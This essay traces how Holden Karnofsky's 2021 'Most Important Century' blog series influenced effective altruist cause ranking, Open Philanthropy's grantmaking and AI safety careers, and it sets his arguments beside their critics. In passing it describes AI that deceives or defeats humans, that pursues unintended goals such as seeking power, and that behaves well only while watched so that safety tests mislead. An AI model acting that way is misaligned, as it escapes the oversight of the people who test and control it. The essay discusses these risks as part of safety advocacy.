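# How the 2021 "Most Important Century" Essays Influenced Effective Altruist Priorities

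## What the 2021 essays argued and whom they addressed

Holden Karnofsky published the eleven essays in the "Most Important Century" series on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. He argued that advanced AI could make the twenty-first century the most important in human history, and that people trying to do good were giving this possibility too little attention. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes and of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm.

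Members of the effective altruism movement try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or time. Much of their disagreement is about cause ranking, the order in which problems such as global poverty, animal welfare and risks from AI deserve resources. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, or among the most important. A longtermist who thinks AI will soon determine what the next billion years look like therefore has reason to rank AI near the top.

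Karnofsky first worked on global poverty, co-founding GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities in global health and development. He then moved to riskier philanthropy by co-founding Open Philanthropy. In his summary of the series, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he credits his change of mind to years of discussion with effective altruists and to research by Open Philanthropy's staff. (Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*.) He claimed almost no originality, writing that much of his thinking came from the researchers Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. He also called the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, very influential. Any estimate of the essays' effect has to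 account for the fact that these ideas were already circulating among effective altruists, so someone who began to worry about AI in 2022 could have picked them up elsewhere.

### Publication and readers

Karnofsky (2021) opened with a roadmap on Cold Takes, *"Most important century" series*, dated 30 June. The Cold Takes archive lists the first essay under 13 July, the last under 15 September and a short summary under 23 September, though the bibliographic record of the summary, Karnofsky (2021), *The "most important century" blog post series*, has 24 September. Supplements followed in October and November. In two with "weak point" in their titles, Karnofsky conceded that he had said too little about how complete the automation would have to be and how AI could lock in the long-run future.

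Karnofsky made the series easy to get. It was available as blog posts, a podcast, a single printable PDF, a free ebook file and a Kindle edition at $0.99, the lowest price the store let him set. The podcast version runs four hours, according to the guide Cold Takes on AI.

In his roadmap on Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that he most wanted to reach people "whose goal is to make the world better". He wrote for laypeople among them, explaining machine learning from the beginning and condensing hundreds of pages of technical reports. The essays appeared in places with much narrower audiences. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (Karnofsky, 2021) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on the same day as on the blog. LessWrong, a related forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, reposted the series with a moderator's note calling it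 perhaps the most compelling statement of its thesis in existence. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, listed all eleven essays and an interview with Karnofsky in *This could be the most important century*. Many of the first readers were probably already familiar with the essays' conclusion.

### From the galaxy to PASTA

The argument begins with space settlement and only later turns to AI. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky proposed that humanity, or some digital descendant of it, could eventually settle the galaxy and stay there for billions of years. He expected readers to suspect a delusion of grandeur, as he had for years, and answered that the alternatives are just as strange. Even if the expansion takes 500 or 100,000 years to begin, the delay is tiny on a galactic timescale, and people alive now still live very early in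 humanity's history. Anyone who thinks the expansion will never happen has to be confident that something will prevent it, such as a hard limit on technology or an extinction that leaves no intelligent machines behind. Karnofsky put the combined probability of all such obstacles above 50%, but denied that anyone could call them overwhelmingly likely. He added that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would make him considerably more sceptical, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop ours.

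Karnofsky did not claim that such a future would be good. His main illustration was "digital people", conscious minds made of software that could be copied, run at different speeds or reset. A society of digital people might abolish disease and poverty. It might also let a ruler reset the environment whenever it drifted from the ruler's wishes, keeping one set of values in place indefinitely. Karnofsky called this lock-in.

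The essays argue that AI could bring about soon what might otherwise happen only eventually. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky coined the term PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for an AI system or collection of systems able to do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. On his account, for most of history more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. PASTA would restore the loop with AI systems in place of people. They would find cheaper ways to build more AI systems, which would then look for further improvements. The systems would only need to match humans at the relevant research, and they could be narrower than "artificial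 general intelligence", a term whose baggage Karnofsky wanted to avoid. The AI of 2021 had not started such a loop because human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, were still the bottleneck.

PASTA is one kind of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky thought it could be dangerous because developers would probably produce it by trial and error, rewarding good results without knowing much about how the system worked inside. He imagined a system that is rewarded whenever it gains control of more electric power, because that tends to accompany technical progress, and that ends up seeking electric power for its own sake. Nobody notices that its goal differs from the intended one until the system is strong enough for this to matter. AI with unintended goals like this is "misaligned", and he thought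 misaligned systems might deceive and defeat humans to achieve their goals.

In his later guide to the series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the possible speed of these changes its most central point. If the long-run future can arrive within decades, we may not be able to put off the stranger risks from AI until we have dealt with the ordinary ones. This widens the audience considerably, because the argument also matters to people who care only about those now alive.

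### When transformative AI might arrive

For his timelines, or probability estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, Karnofsky relied most on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. He summarised the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Cotra asked how much it would cost to train an AI model about as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that humans do, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. The cost depends on the size of the model, which she set at roughly ten times the human brain to allow for less efficient design, and on the length of the task. Training takes an enormous number of attempts, and an attempt that lasts weeks costs far more than one that lasts a second. At 2021 prices, training a model of that size on tasks lasting days to months would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth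 in the world. But computing gets cheaper, and Cotra projected that AI laboratories might in time spend a trillion dollars or more on large models. Her forecast depends on when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Because she treated every input as uncertain and tried several anchors, the result is a spread of probabilities over many years.

Technical reviewers said the length of the task was the most contentious part. Writing an essay looks like a long task, but a model that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole one by repeating that step. If most valuable work can be broken up this way, training would take much less computing power than Cotra supposed. An objection from the other side is that computing power may not be the real obstacle, since someone also has to find a way to give a machine millions of tries at doing science. Karnofsky thought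 the report was more likely to err by being too conservative, but he kept his own dates close to it out of what he described as an intuitive preference for caution. One group of critics later attacked these dates as too late. In a November follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky said that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

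Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, set his estimates beside three others:

| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |
| Bio Anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| "Semi-informative priors" report | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The agreement with AI researchers is weaker support than it looks. A minority of those surveyed were asked the question in slightly different words and gave much later dates, and Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers were not thinking very hard about it. The last row comes from another Open Philanthropy report, which deliberately ignores the details of AI and considers only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The survey and this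 report concern human-level or general AI, which Karnofsky treated as at least as demanding as PASTA. Based on this report alone, the chance by 2100 would be about one in five, compared with Karnofsky's two in three. Much of the confidence therefore rests on Bio Anchors, a single method with little history behind it, as Karnofsky acknowledged.

### What "most important" means

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* distinguishes two senses of the title phrase. In the weaker sense, this century is the most important for humanity because humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events, which makes it our best chance to influence what comes after. Karnofsky gave this at least a 50% chance if something like PASTA arrives this century. In the stronger sense, this century is the most important for all intelligent life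 in the galaxy because whoever or whatever takes over will create stable civilisations whose values stay fixed for billions of years. He gave this at least a 25% chance, on the same condition.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, the essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky put the probability of the series' title claim at 15–30%, a range that covers both senses of the claim. Multiplying his conditional figures roughly reproduces this range, since two-thirds times one half is about 33%, and half of that is about 17%. Those figures are minimums, so the products are too, but they are still lower than the title might suggest. A reader could accept all his stated odds and still think some other century will probably matter more. Karnofsky meant the phrase largely as a wake-up call, and said he would think the general idea importantly right even if the superlative was wrong. Critics later complained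 that he had not given a clear measure of "importance".

One objection to Karnofsky's estimate of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century is that it is absurdly high. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of being the most important, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years the chance is far smaller. Karnofsky replied that ours is not a century picked at random. If humanity has a 10% chance of launching a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has on average a one in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admitted that this still left his estimate about a hundred times too high (on his figures the factor is between 150 and 300), so he needed further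 reasons to think the present unusual.

Karnofsky pointed out in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy's growth of a few per cent a year, which feels normal after generations, is near its historical high and cannot continue for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms. Sooner or later, growth must slow, collapse or accelerate further. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history put together. David Roodman's report for Open Philanthropy extended the long historical acceleration forward and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he cautioned that the model fits the industrial revolution badly and that readers should take the projection loosely. The attempt to build AI dates only from about 1956, so the coming decades will account for a large share of all the effort ever put into it. None of this shows that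 PASTA is coming, but it makes a forecast of rapid change less outlandish as a starting point, which is all the argument requires.

No body of experts supported the thesis, and Karnofsky granted that the group discussing it was small, homogeneous and insular. He argued for acting anyway, because transformative AI might arrive before a mature field of forecasters did, and because a person who waits for consensus on every subject will never be early to anything important. He accepted "some risk of self-delusion" in doing so. Critics within the movement later questioned whether that risk was worth taking.

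### A call to vigilance

Karnofsky argued that the stakes were enormous but declined to say exactly what people should do about them. In the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* he described two opposing outlooks. People with the "caution" outlook fear that a race will produce misaligned AI, and they want to slow down and cooperate. People with the "competition" outlook care most about which country or company gets there first, and may want to help the one they favour move faster. He took both seriously and worried that people would be drawn to the competition outlook more than they should be. Specialists disagreed too much to settle how hard misalignment would be to avoid. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that misalignment would drastically damage the future below 5%, and others put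 it above 95%.

Karnofsky thought a few kinds of work were worthwhile whichever outlook was right: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, efforts to make governments more thoughtful and inclusive, and building communities of people who take the prospect seriously, particularly inside AI laboratories and governments. He saw money as less of a constraint than the shortage of people who understood the problem well enough to spend it. Even a trillion dollars sent to the right place, he wrote, would not let everyone stop worrying.

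The series ends with *Call to Vigilance*, in which Karnofsky asked convinced readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could and otherwise to put themselves in a position to help later, rather than rush to "do something" and then move on. They might learn about AI or national security policy, or shift their careers when a chance came up. They might also get to know others with the same concern, and he recommended the effective altruism community as the best place available to do so. He included a form where readers could list their skills and interests, because he and his colleagues often needed to find a particular kind of person and did not know who was available.

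A series like this can influence a movement in at least three ways. It can change beliefs, leading readers to shorten their AI timelines or rank AI higher among causes. It can change where money goes. It can also change careers, by drawing people into AI safety work or keeping them there. These effects can occur separately. A reader might come to rank AI first but stay in the same job, and a student might enter the field through a course that assigns the essays without ever forming a view on those timelines. The effect on money is the hardest to trace to the essays, because their author helped run the largest funder and his colleagues had produced many of the underlying forecasts to guide its longtermist grants. A rise in AI grants after 2021 could be due entirely to that research rather than to its publication on a blog.

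## Open Philanthropy's account: writing down the reasons it already acted on

Karnofsky says he wrote the essays because Open Philanthropy was already spending money based on an argument that nobody had set out in one place. His fullest explanation is in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), an interview he gave Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that August, while the series was still coming out. Wiblin was a sympathetic interviewer who called the series outstanding, and he disclosed that Open Philanthropy was one of his organisation's biggest funders. Even so, Karnofsky raised several of the better objections himself.

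### A bet that outsiders could not check

He told Wiblin that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team had for some time been making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. The team had worked out its reasons, not very rigorously, in conversations, on whiteboards and in Google Docs. He called betting this way "very unhealthy" because sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. Explaining the view in person did not work either, because there was too much to explain before the other person could begin to object.

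This is a good reason to publish, whatever one thinks of the hypothesis. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is a small field, so the largest funder's choices help decide which projects exist. If only colleagues who already accept the argument read it, a mistake in it can last for years.

Karnofsky also said his team relied on there being "a really good chance" that this is the most important century. He raised the argument that even a 0.1% chance would justify much of the same work, because the stakes are so large, but he wasn't sure that it succeeded. Relying on a good chance makes the view easier to test, because research could well show that the chance is poor, while hardly any discovery about AI could push a probability below one in a thousand.

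Karnofsky also wrote the essays because too few people saw the world as his team did. Open Philanthropy was giving tens of millions of dollars to longtermist causes and had far more available, but he doubted that even an exhaustive search for good people to fund would double its annual giving. People who did not share the team's picture of the future struggled to come up with projects he was excited to fund. Wiblin concluded that Open Philanthropy needed more people with its worldview and had not explained that worldview in public for a long time. Karnofsky only partly agreed. He said that he had written much of the series in his own time, and that a lot of it came from frustration at having nothing to point people to.

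Karnofsky wanted both criticism and more people to join his efforts. These aims are compatible but call for different readers, since a sceptic who finds a flaw and walks away provides the scrutiny he asked for but does nothing about the shortage of grantees. In his summary on Cold Takes, he wrote in one sentence that he wanted either more attention on the thesis or more chances to be criticised and change his mind. Good Ventures' *Holden Karnofsky on the Most Important Century*, a one-sentence notice of the interview on the website of Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, mentions the worldview behind the longtermist team's grants and the hope that more people will join Karnofsky's efforts, but it doesn't mention sceptics. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that the hope for recruits was easier to advertise than the hope for criticism.

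### Five reports and one argument

Open Philanthropy had begun addressing the problem about two years before the interview, through a programme called worldview investigations. Its researchers wrote up each of the longtermist team's most important beliefs in technical detail and at length, so that a sceptic could engage with it. Karnofsky listed five of the reports for Wiblin.

Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain, a figure needed to judge how far machines have to go. Karnofsky concluded from the estimate that even the most powerful computers of 2021 were rarely within range of a brain, and he wrote on Cold Takes that no AI model had yet been even 1% as big, measured by the computations it performs. This gave him an answer to people who saw little to worry about in the AI of the time. If the models were still so much smaller than brains, their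 weakness was weak evidence of what larger ones would do, and a few decades might be enough to build those. He compared the situation to the early phase of the COVID pandemic, when the trend was visible but schools were still open and hospitals were not yet full.

Cotra's report was Bio Anchors, the main basis for Karnofsky's dates. Tom Davidson wrote two of the five. In one he asked whether advanced AI could drive explosive economic growth, and surveyed how economists model growth. Many of these models, though not all, include the feedback loop that Karnofsky used in the essays. Davidson's other report was the "semi-informative priors" forecast, which gave the lowest probabilities of any source Karnofsky used. Open Philanthropy published it anyway, which is some evidence that the researchers were not simply giving the answer their employer wanted.

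The fifth was Roodman's projection of explosive growth, in which the curve goes to infinity this century. No real economy can do that, which is one more reason to treat the projection as rough.

Karnofsky thought the reports were excellent but dense, and it was hard to see how they fitted together. The essays put them in order. Roughly, Carlsmith's report supplied a quantity that Cotra's needed, Cotra's supplied a date, Davidson's growth report described what might happen after that date, and Roodman's gave a reason not to dismiss that outcome as unprecedented. Davidson's timelines report checked the date using a method that deliberately ignored the details.

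The essays also addressed a doubt that Karnofsky had held for years. When he was funding bed nets, people would tell him to work on AI alignment instead, and he would answer that they had a great deal to prove before he gave up work supported by randomised trials. He told Wiblin that much of the series was an attempt to lower this burden of proof. He said that *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI more capable than people, was mainly about what could happen eventually, while his series was mainly about when it could happen.

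Open Philanthropy's account holds up well on timing, where the essays condense research that the organisation had commissioned and published. It fits the rest of the argument less well. None of the five reports is about whether a civilisation could spread through the galaxy, whether someone could lock in its values for billions of years, or whether AI systems would turn out misaligned. Karnofsky relied for these points on his own reasoning and on older discussions among effective altruists and people in related communities. Yet the case for calling the century "most important", and not merely eventful, depends on them, and a sceptic who wanted to check them had much less to read.

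Wiblin asked what further research might change his mind, and Karnofsky gave three examples. Someone might compare AI with animals and find that honeybees easily do things that the largest models cannot approach, which would suggest that brains compute far more than Carlsmith estimated or do something cleverer. (One researcher, Guille Costa, had already compared AI systems with honeybees on learning from a few examples, without a clear result.) Better projections might show that computing would stop getting cheaper within ten years. Or AI researchers might establish that nobody could build a training environment for the tasks that matter. He said a finding like the one about computing would not have made him drop the subject, but he would have had "a lot less energy" for it. These are real tests of his view, and he could have chosen safer ones, but he expected his view to pass them. He thought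 better projections of computing would come out much like the existing ones, and he had trouble seeing how anyone could reasonably give the whole hypothesis less than about a 10% chance of being true.

### The argument before a wider audience

In October, Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky for a much larger and less specialised audience in The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021). Karnofsky presented the series as the result of an inquiry. He said his job was to look for important and neglected ideas, and that a team at Open Philanthropy had spent several years looking for weak points in the thesis about AI. He called the thesis "a serious possibility" that deserved far more attention, but would not say that he knew it was true or that it would happen. He was writing in public partly so that other people could show him where he was wrong.

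Klein objected that new drugs need human trials and houses need wood, so a flood of ideas from AI systems might run into material limits before it improved anyone's life. Karnofsky answered that enough minds could produce a very large number of candidate drugs at once, even if each then had to wait a few years for its trials. He added that if nobody found a way to use the AI systems' output to improve human welfare, the development would be more alarming and no less important. This is a fair defence of the title claim, since a century can be decisive and bad, but it leaves Klein's doubt about speed largely unanswered.

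Klein also asked whether people should refrain from building such systems. Karnofsky said that if it were up to him, the world would go slowly and include many more people in the decision, but that the economic incentives were too strong. "I think this is coming," he said, and the thing to do was to prepare for it. He went back to speaking conditionally a few minutes later. But the exchange shows how the thesis shifts from a possibility to a working assumption when the conversation turns to action, because people can't plan for an event without assuming it will occur.

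### From hypothesis to premise

In August, Karnofsky had told Wiblin about the "hypothesis" that guided the longtermist team and, shortly afterwards, called it a "premise" that was likely enough to drive many of the team's decisions. Open Philanthropy was evidently already treating it as a premise, but in the essays and his summary Karnofsky still presented it as a hypothesis to take seriously until a proper field of AI forecasting existed and could examine it.

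In 2021, Karnofsky lacked practical advice to offer. He told Wiblin that the best case against spending one's life on the most important century was that the "so what" was "under-baked". Open Philanthropy funded a lot of alignment research, but he could not claim that any of it was making people noticeably safer. This had been his biggest hesitation about publishing at all. His writing over the next year and a half was largely an attempt to provide the missing advice.

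The change in the phrase was already clear by 24 February 2022, when Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, described his highest-priority cause as "making the best of the most important century" and said that a shortage of good research was holding it back. He wanted to know how hard alignment would be and which experiments would tell us, what result would merit a $1 billion prize, and how an AI laboratory or a government should behave when it was close to building transformative AI. He guessed that fewer than 20 people, across all organisations with more than one employee, were working full time on these questions. The answers, he explained, would affect funding. Funders could spend heavily on spreading the message that alignment was very hard and on cooperation between rivals if there were good arguments for that view, while good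 arguments that it was easy would let them help the countries or companies most likely to use AI wisely to develop it sooner.

Karnofsky listed eleven questions, and none is about whether transformative AI will arrive this century or whether the century is the most important one. The omission is understandable, because he was choosing questions whose answers would change what people did, and Bio Anchors had already started a good deal of debate about dates. But he also drew a conclusion about how to rank causes. Some effective altruists hoped to find "Cause X", a problem more important than any the movement was working on. Karnofsky wrote that anyone who accepts "the premise that this century is more likely than not to see transformative AI" has serious reason to doubt that they will find one. He reasoned that a wiser civilisation with well-behaved AI would be better able to deal with whatever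 else turns out to matter, so getting there safely comes first. He also thought that effective altruists had made no comparable discovery in over a decade, which suggested they had already found the easy ones.

The reasoning is valid as far as it goes, but it relies unusually heavily on a contested forecast. If a reader accepts that forecast, almost every competing cause becomes something to sort out later with the help of AI, and looking for other causes begins to seem a poor use of talent. By the end of that month, 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* had a note recommending the list as particularly high-impact, so the framing reached people choosing research topics almost at once.

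The follow-up essays went further in the same direction. Karnofsky filed them on Cold Takes under the tag "ImplicationsOfMostImportantCentury". He published an early one, on how AI could defeat humanity, in June 2022, and ten more between 29 November 2022 and 24 February 2023. The first six of those ten are mostly about what might go wrong and why people might still avoid it, with titles such as *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* and *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. In the last four he advised particular groups, and all four titles include "help with the most important century".

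Karnofsky's advice to job-seekers started from the idea that people are far better at their jobs than at anything else, so most of the good they can do will come from full-time work. His table of options on Cold Takes shows which people each kind of work suits. He thought AI companies had room for generalists and that working at one had major advantages and drawbacks. Careers in government or policy research, he thought, would probably take a long time to have an effect. People with a strong record could do forecasting part-time. Most of the opportunities were in the United States and Britain.

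A separate essay covered how AI companies could increase or reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Karnofsky (2023) was more hesitant in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, where he wrote that governments might be crucial in the long run but that caution was probably best for now. In his guide on Cold Takes, he called these suggestions preliminary and hoped to replace them.

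In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, his Cold Takes essay for communicators, Karnofsky spends one opening sentence recalling that he had argued for the thesis, then turns to the question "So what? What can I do to help?" He dismisses his earlier suggestions as "pretty lame" and now wants readers to explain a few difficult points well enough for their listeners to hold their own in a detailed argument. One is that AI systems might behave well only while people are watching or able to stop them, so reassuring tests could mislead. Another is that companies should have to show a system is safe before they release it.

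He also listed messages he would rather people not spread in isolation, beginning with the general claim that powerful AI is important and may come soon. People who hear only that may decide that the right country or company should build it first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, though he gave no examples. He was particularly worried about national security officials, whom he saw as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. Yet the 2021 essays set out mainly to establish that powerful AI is important and may come soon. He acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote and explained why he had written them anyway. He also disagreed with the view that efforts to raise awareness of AI's dangers had so far done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI. But if he was right about how listeners react, his wish for more people to see the world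 as his team did was riskier than it had sounded in 2021.

Karnofsky's advice was a planned continuation, since he had told Wiblin in 2021 that he was still working on the implications. Arguing the whole thesis again at the start of every essay would have been impractical, and he kept the hedge "could" in his opening line for communicators. Open Philanthropy also kept asking for objections. Schukraft (2023), announcing the winners of an essay contest that September, wrote that the organisation was still interested in challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants.

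The order in which a newcomer might meet the ideas changed. In the summer of 2021, a newcomer to the blog read the argument and its weaknesses before being asked to be vigilant. By February 2023, someone looking for a job could start with a long piece about careers whose title mentioned the century's importance. Karnofsky used the phrase again for a later post about job openings, listed on Cold Takes. A reader who trusted him could easily go from that post to an application without looking at a forecast.

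### Which came first

The best evidence that the beliefs preceded the essays is a passage Klein read out from Open Philanthropy's 2018 update on how it ranked causes. In it, Open Philanthropy said it would probably recommend giving longtermist work the largest share of its money, "at least 50 percent of all available capital". The update came three years before Cold Takes. It is better evidence than anything Karnofsky said in 2021, because he was then promoting the series and describing his motives from memory. But the passage describes a plan, and Klein noted that the figures could change. Longtermist work also includes pandemic preparation, so the 50 percent was not necessarily all for AI.

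Karnofsky became more confident after the plan was already in place. He told Wiblin that he had recently become "a little more solid" in his feeling about the century, and he credited his conviction partly to the worldview investigations. Open Philanthropy had made a large bet, paid researchers to examine it, and become more confident as their reports came in. The research may well have strengthened its priorities. The essays, which summarised that research for other people, cannot have produced a plan from 2018, and Karnofsky's own team probably learned little from them.

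The essays could still have affected what Open Philanthropy spent. If Karnofsky was right that a shortage of like-minded people was limiting its grants, then each reader who was persuaded and started a project gave the organisation something new to fund, even if its priorities stayed the same. The essays had more room to persuade people outside the organisation. Most effective altruists had never seen the Google Docs, and few had the patience for the technical reports, so the series could have been the first complete version of the argument they read.

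Wiblin mentioned that some smart people at Open Philanthropy had heard most of the argument but did not let it guide their work. This did not trouble Karnofsky, who said that different people wanted to make different bets and that he did not want his organisation or the effective altruism community to be "all in on one bet".

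## The internal critics: speculation accepted as consensus

Karnofsky did not want effective altruism to stake everything on one bet, but some members thought the movement had become too receptive to his argument. The fullest statement of this view appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2023. The critic had moved from academia to the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and he thanked Open Philanthropy, among others, for supporting him while he wrote. He accused Karnofsky of making an argument too vague to test, and his colleagues of believing it anyway. Anyone can check the first complaint against the essays, but the second is about their readers and could be true even if the argument is sound.

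The forum critic did not list Karnofsky's mistakes, and he expected this to frustrate readers. He explained that a critic has to make a vague claim precise before attacking it, which means doing the original writer's work. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, had to choose a definition of importance before he could disagree. The forum critic saw no reason to do the same for an argument he didn't expect to improve.

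### What would make a century the most important

The critic found no measure of importance in the essays, or even a test that a century could pass or fail, and a writer needs one or the other to show that one century matters more than all the others. Karnofsky had distinguished two senses of "most important century" on Cold Takes, but the critic thought the definition of the weaker one already contained the argument, since it makes the century the most important "due to" the change Karnofsky was predicting. He compared this to saying that four is the most important number because it equals two plus two.

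The charge is fair when applied to the weaker sense, but less so for the stronger one. Karnofsky seems to have had in mind the chance to influence what comes later. If nobody can change a civilisation's values once they are fixed, the century in which that happens is the last chance to affect them, and could therefore matter more than any other. A reader commenting on the forum copy of Karnofsky's essay on the burden of proof raised the possibility that humans might instead lose control of events this century, while their successors go on to have greater upheavals. If several more revolutions as large as the industrial one lie ahead, the probability that this century is the most important could fall by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, with little effect on what anyone should do now.

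Another reader replied that AI might speed up change so much that many of those later revolutions would also happen this century, and did not see how the chance of this could be as low as 10%. Karnofsky similarly answered that PASTA could fit the events of many ordinary centuries into one.

If importance means influence, earlier centuries could also qualify as the most important. The first reader suggested that the best opportunities to affect the arrival of AI may have come when the West became dominant, during the world wars or in the Cold War. Karnofsky replied that the effects of actions so long ago were chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken close to the transition. This is plausible, but it is a substantial claim about how far ahead people can foresee the results of their actions, and Karnofsky gave it only a footnote.

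The critic also objected to the word "could" in the claim that this could be the most important century, because it fits a one-in-a-million chance as well as a 90% chance. Karnofsky gave a figure of 15–30% in a later essay, but the critic thought that because it came so late and applied to the thesis "in one sense or another", readers were left to interpret "could" according to how convinced they felt. This is harsh on a writer who put a probability on each main step and invited readers to multiply them. But it is a fair complaint about presentation, because someone who read only the summary would not have seen that calculation.

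He worried that a vague claim gets more agreement than any precise version of it would. Some forum comments support this. One reader suggested dropping the words "most important" and took Karnofsky to mean that civilisation is passing through a brief, dangerous bottleneck, after which it will be much safer. Another said the essays pointed to something very big that nobody could yet express precisely, though everyone got the general intention. Both were defending the series, but they were defending different claims. The critic told the second reader that he found it odd to have to say that people should be careful with ideas that everybody more or less gets but that stay hard to explain.

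The critic was most suspicious of Karnofsky's remark that the general idea would still be "importantly right" even if the title claim turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky was still using the phrase in 2023. The critic thought the remark let Karnofsky keep a striking slogan and, when challenged, say he had never meant it literally, and he wondered whether this was a fundraiser's habit.

Karnofsky had defended the phrase well before then. The reader who raised the later revolutions had asked him to concentrate on the claim that AI will be "really, really big". Karnofsky answered that he had struggled with this and had considered "extraordinarily important century", but thought it failed to convey how strong the claim was. He said most readers started so far from his view that the stronger phrase would give them a more accurate impression. He also thought the phrase still had decent odds of being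 literally true. This is a reasonable way to choose a title for the general public. It works less well for people who were already worried about AI, because they started much closer to his view and the same phrase could lead them to a stronger view than his.

A sceptical viewer commenting on *The most important century*, a forum post presenting an animated version of the argument, asked whether our choices would change if this were only the seventeenth most important century. Most would not. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to know how likely transformative AI is, how dangerous it would be and whether anything can be done about it. Calling this century the most important adds very little, so the critic could be right that the label is vague without weakening the case for ranking AI near the top.

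### The low prior

The critic next objected to how Karnofsky dealt with the tiny probability that a century picked at random is the most important, which is less than one in ten million if civilisation lasts for billions of years. Another way to reach a tiny probability is to treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. *The most important century is not unlikely*, a forum post that takes Karnofsky's side, describes the worry that if a galaxy-wide civilisation arises, nearly everyone will be born long after us, so a randomly chosen person should expect to live billions of years from now.

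Karnofsky said the objection was close to his biggest past source of hesitation, but answered that there are "plenty of markers that this is not an average century". The critic accepted that some fact about the present could make a generally unlikely event likely, but thought Karnofsky had not connected the facts he cited to the event he predicted. It may be true that today's economic growth cannot last, but it doesn't follow that fast-growing centuries tend to produce transformative AI. In the critic's view, Karnofsky listed several ways in which the present is strange and then treated them as justification for believing other strange things.

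He also objected to Karnofsky's suggestion that we should be open to very disruptive changes over several decades, and should therefore take careful estimates seriously even when they involve a lot of guesswork. Someone who has very little idea when transformative AI will arrive has to allow that it might arrive much later, and so needs good reasons to think it will come before 2100.

One of the critic's supporters calculated that moving from a chance of one in ten million to about one in five requires evidence 2.5 million times as likely if Karnofsky's thesis is true as if it is false. But Karnofsky's argument about an early launch into the galaxy had already raised the chance to about one in 1,000 before his final step, so the remaining evidence only had to favour the thesis by a factor of about 250. The galaxy argument therefore covered most of the distance between the prior and the conclusion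 before he considered AI.

This step is less arbitrary than the critic suggested, because it connects the fact that we live very early in the history of technology to the chance of living near the launch. Its weak point is the 10% chance of a launch within 100 centuries, which Karnofsky assumed because it seemed reasonable to him. If the true figure is a hundredth of that, the required factor is a hundred times larger.

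Karnofsky had a better connection available in the "semi-informative priors" report, which put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 at 20% (the full range was 5% to 35%). How recently people began trying to build AI plainly bears on whether they will soon succeed. The result depends less than one might expect on the starting date, because the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research and computation devoted to the attempt, even if the count starts with the first civilisations 10,000 years ago. Multiplying the 20% by Karnofsky's own minimum figures for what follows gives at least 10% for the weaker sense of "most important" and at least 5% for the stronger one. These figures are about a third of his headline range, and they do not rely on Bio Anchors or on how strange the times are. The other factors in the multiplication are Karnofsky's judgements, with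 no technical report behind them.

Another reader argued that the long acceleration may already have ended. In earlier history, the world economy was usually growing faster after three doublings than before them. It has doubled three times since 1965, but annual growth has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. The reader could find no precedent for this, and added that progress in computer hardware was slowing too. Karnofsky called these points "quite important". He said that based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%, and that the analysis of AI itself raised his estimate above 50%.

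The critic was right that living in unusual times is weak evidence, and Karnofsky largely agreed. He used it only to lower the burden of proof and based his confidence mostly on the forecasts.

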